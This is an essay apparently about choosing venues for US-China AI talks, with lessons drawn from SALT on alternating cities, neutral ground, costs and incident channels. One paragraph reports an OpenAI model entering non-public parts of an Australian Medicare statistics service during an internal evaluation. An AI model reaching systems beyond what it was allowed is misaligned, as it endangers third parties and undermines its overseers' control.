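The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Bessent said beforehand that it would "advance" the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials may also have met separately without announcing it, or planned to meet in the last week of the month. Trump was in Shenzhen for the year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which China was hosting, so if the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, the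 AI negotiators did not choose the site.

The SALT negotiators handled this better by announcing the date and city of their second session before they left the first. A government that has publicly named a day and a city has to explain itself if its delegation does not appear, which makes the commitment harder to drop than a promise to meet "by November."

### Who hosts other meetings

The presidents have alternated between their countries all year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet in Miami in December. This alternation was not entirely a deliberate exchange of visits. The Beijing and Washington meetings were visits for their own sake, but the Shenzhen and Miami meetings were tied to summits that the two countries were already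 due to host in 2026, APEC in China and the Group of 20 (G20) in the United States.

Taking turns still gave each president a chance to repay the other's hospitality. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, as Trump had received him in Washington. According to Ng, Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Such gestures help leaders, but they would probably get in the way of experts trying to define an incident, who need several uneventful days together.

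The trade consultations, under which the September AI talks took place, have moved around much more. In 2025 Bessent and He met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. They reached a tariff truce without a permanent seat or a fixed pair of cities. But each meeting lasted only a few days, while the average SALT session lasted more than ten weeks. Negotiators who stay for a weekend can work in a borrowed government building with the equipment they bring.

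The international AI summits also change host each time. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in February 2026. Each host gave its summit a new emphasis and name, such as the "AI Safety Summit" in Britain, the "AI Action Summit" in France and the "AI Impact Summit" in India. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Park declaration. China also signed the Paris declaration, but the United States did not. Changing hosts can give many countries a stake in a subject, but two governments trying to finish one agreement would have trouble if a new host rewrote the agenda every year.

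The United Nations has chosen something closer to the SALT pattern. When the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, it planned one meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and another in New York in 2027, each alongside an existing UN conference. This saves money, since many delegates would be in those cities anyway. Every member state can attend, so the choice of venues has nothing to do with settling a dispute between two parties.

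### What may carry over from SALT

Washington and Moscow ended their argument over where to hold the SALT talks by adding a second city. There is no sign of a similar argument between Washington and Beijing over AI talks, but one could start. A government that disliked a decision on chips might refuse to send its officials to the other's capital, or propose a city that the other found unsuitable. Agreeing on two cities in advance would offer some protection against such a dispute.

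Whether that insurance is worth buying depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance in a given year of a dispute over a single site, *D* the weeks of work that a dispute would cost, and *c* the weeks of work that moving between two cities costs each year. Alternation pays if

*pD* > *c*.

If a dispute over the venue would delay talks by 12 weeks and moving would take two, alternating saves time on average when the chance of a dispute is above one in six. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why alternation made sense in 1969, when the American and Soviet governments had already quarrelled over the site, and why the case for it is weaker today.

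Breaks between sessions should be at least as useful in AI talks as they were in missile talks. SALT recesses averaged ten weeks. The gap between the September talks and the end of November was almost the same, at 71 days, though apparently not by design. The Chinese authorities needed weeks in the summer to choose their participants. Officials on both sides also have to consult more people than Smith and Semenov did, because other ministries and the companies that build the models have an interest in the outcome.

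AI talks would also benefit from a host that stays in the background, which would depend partly on the building. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September agreement that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Days later Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry stressed that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters would therefore please China and irritate the United States before talks began. The two countries could avoid this by meeting in their own missions in Geneva, much as the SALT delegations avoided depending on Finnish rooms.

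The host would also need to stay out of the substance of the talks. Finland gained from SALT partly because it did so. A modern host might find this harder, because AI summit hosts expect to produce a declaration and many governments have AI laws or institutes they would like to promote. The host's own companies and citizens also use the technology and could suffer from an accident.

Leaders have already moved faster than their officials. Rubio had nothing to announce on 10 November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Kissinger and Dobrynin also moved faster than Smith in 1971 and 1972, but they worked in secret, while Trump and Xi met in front of cameras. Rubio's vagueness does not show that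 anyone withheld information from him.

Bessent made the presidents' agreement sound clearer than it is. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI systems make, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second promise is much weaker because it would let a system choose individual targets within an operation that a person had started. The Chinese account includes Xi's wish for AI to remain under human control, but no agreement on military use. Both accounts could be accurate if the presidents agreed on a general principle and Bessent described how the United States interprets it.

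Someone still has to define "major" and "involved". The joint statement of May 1971 had the same weakness, and the SALT delegations needed another year to turn it into two agreements. The presidents can decide whether there will be a rule, but they can't easily draft one in an hour-long meeting that also covers trade, Taiwan and Iran. So officials need a regular place and time to meet, even if the presidents make the main decisions.

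### What is different from 1969

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they negotiated over, but private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a government may learn of an accident only when a company reports it. According to EconoTimes, in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An incident like that begins inside an American company and affects a third country, and Chinese officials could hear of it only if the company told the US government and the government chose to tell them.

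Before the September talks, American officials suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-directed cyberattacks, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (Chen, 2026). To do this, the companies' engineers would have to join the talks or meet separately. That affects the choice of venue, because diplomats have legal immunity in the host country, while company employees normally do not unless their government adds them to its delegation. An American engineer might reasonably worry about carrying knowledge of an unreleased model into China, and a Chinese engineer about travelling to the United States, so meeting in Geneva would reassure both.

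Another way to include companies is to hold meetings that are less official. In August about 40 Chinese and American participants discussed AI among other subjects in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Officials and private individuals attend "Track 1.5" meetings together. The Chinese Communist Party's international department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted this one jointly, so each side had its own host. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level, and that California could go first and build trust. Several of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters there, so talks in California would at least be close to the people who know the models best.

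The subject of the AI talks also changes faster than that of SALT. Missile silos stayed the same over the two and a half years of SALT, while the AI agenda has shifted within months. In May Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, analysts told Reuters that Chinese priorities included Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with strong hacking abilities, and possible US restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By September the talks had turned to incident alerts, and in November Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing models before release. Some of this is the normal widening of an agenda, but at least one of the July concerns was about a single product.

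Any definitions the two sides agreed on would go out of date quickly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to attempt basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model. If the two sides defined it by the amount of computing used in training, developers might reach the same abilities with much less within a year, and the definition would miss models that worried everyone. Long SALT-style sessions three months apart would suit the slow political questions, but a small group speaking every week by secure video would probably handle the technical ones better than meetings in any city.

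Spying has also changed since Smith warned his staff about Soviet agents. Intelligence services can now attack a delegate's phone and laptop from anywhere, so meeting far from the adversary's borders gives less protection than it once did. But the host still controls the buildings and the local mobile network. In Washington or Beijing, the visiting delegation's host would be the other side's government, which is a stronger argument for neutral ground than any Smith had against Helsinki. Neutral countries also have intelligence services, and all of them would be interested in the talks.

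There are also fewer obvious hosts. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and is now a treaty ally of the United States, so Helsinki could not offer China the neutral ground it offered the Soviet Union. Austria still has its neutrality law, but it belongs to the European Union, which regulates American and Chinese AI companies. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU and hosted the Geneva talks. Neutrality may not be essential, though, because Chinese officials negotiated over trade in London, Madrid and Stockholm, all capitals of NATO members. They might be more particular about the venue for talks that touch on military uses of AI.

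### An illustration: four sessions in a year

This example is invented. Two 20-person delegations meet for four two-week sessions, with 11-week recesses between them. In one version they alternate between Geneva, which has hosted such talks before, and Vienna, which hosted SALT. In the other they alternate between their own capitals.

| Session | Two neutral cities | Two capitals |
|---|---|---|
| January | Geneva | Washington |
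| April | Vienna | Beijing |
| July | Geneva | Washington |
| October | Vienna | Beijing |

If a return flight costs $3,000 and a delegate needs $400 a day for a hotel and meals, talks in a neutral city cost twice as much as talks in either country's capital, because both delegations have to travel instead of one.

| | Geneva and Vienna | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Return journeys | 160 | 80 |
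| Nights away from home | 2,240 | 1,120 |
| Travel and lodging | about $1.4 million | about $0.7 million |
| Distance per American delegate | about 55,000 km | about 45,000 km |
| Distance per Chinese delegate | about 63,000 km | about 45,000 km |

The difference of roughly $700,000 a year is trivial for either government. The demand on senior officials' time matters more. Each would spend eight weeks a year abroad under the neutral-venue arrangement and four under the other, and few people can speak with authority about both AI and national security. Secure rooms should be less of a problem than they were in Helsinki in 1969, because both countries keep permanent missions to the United Nations in Geneva and Vienna, and the delegations could take turns hosting at their missions.

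If the talks alternated between neutral cities, choosing the first would cause little trouble, since neither government gains much from Geneva over Vienna. If they alternated between the capitals, the January session would be in one side's capital, and the other side would want something in return or a coin toss. The home delegation could also get new instructions more easily, as it could have in SALT, and the 12- or 13-hour time difference between Washington and Beijing would add to that advantage. Geneva is six hours ahead of Washington and six or seven behind Beijing, so both delegations could reach their capitals during some part of the working day.

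The capitals would be better than a neutral city for learning about each other's methods. If the April session concerned how to test a model before release, American delegates in Beijing could watch the staff of a Chinese laboratory do it, instead of looking at slides in Vienna. The company and the government would have to allow the visit.

In the second version, if the US government announced new limits on chip sales to China in June, a month before the Chinese delegation was due in Washington, China's government would have to decide whether going would look like acceptance. The delegation could attend talks in Geneva with less embarrassment, as Semenov's delegation did in Vienna during the Cambodia crisis. But recent experience suggests that the danger is modest. AsiaOne reported that on Monday 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access to advanced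 chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Trump was in Shenzhen by Wednesday, and Xi received him warmly.

A third choice is to stay in Geneva all year, which would keep the talks on neutral ground and avoid the need for a second set of rooms. On the figures used earlier, Vienna would be worth adding only if the two governments saw at least a one-in-six chance of falling out over Geneva.

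### The case that the venue hardly matters

A sceptic could say that the venue matters too little to deserve this much attention. US and Chinese officials have met on AI once in a neutral city and once in the United States. The neutral meeting produced no joint statement and had no known follow-up under the same president, while the American one led to a dialogue and an incident channel within a week. Two meetings are too few to show whether the venue made a difference, and a state visit immediately followed the second, but the results do not favour neutral ground.

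Some of this work has not required officials to be in the same city. Ng reports that on 13 November American and Chinese officials met by video conference for the first meeting of their Board of Trade, a new body that negotiates tariff cuts. The incident channel will have no venue. It will depend on having someone at each end who answers at any hour and knows what to do with the message.

The remaining difficulties have little to do with where the talks are held. EconoTimes notes that the governments have not publicly said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggested starting with technical information that reveals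 nothing sensitive. The two governments also use different names for their dialogue.

SALT also supports doubts that the venue matters much. Its biggest bargains were struck in Washington and Moscow, and if the choice of neutral city had mattered a great deal, at least one government would probably have fought harder over it.

This is mostly right for now, while the presidents visit each other every couple of months and their officials can attach an AI meeting to almost any trip. It is less convincing for a year in which the visits stop. All the meetings of 2026 depended on good relations between Trump and Xi, and the trade truce they extended in September runs only until 10 January 2027. If relations worsened, a session in Beijing or Washington would be among the first things either government cancelled, and a video call would not suit officials who need to discuss secret material. A neutral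 city with dates already agreed would give them somewhere to meet. They could easily choose one now, while neither has a reason to object to the other's suggestion.
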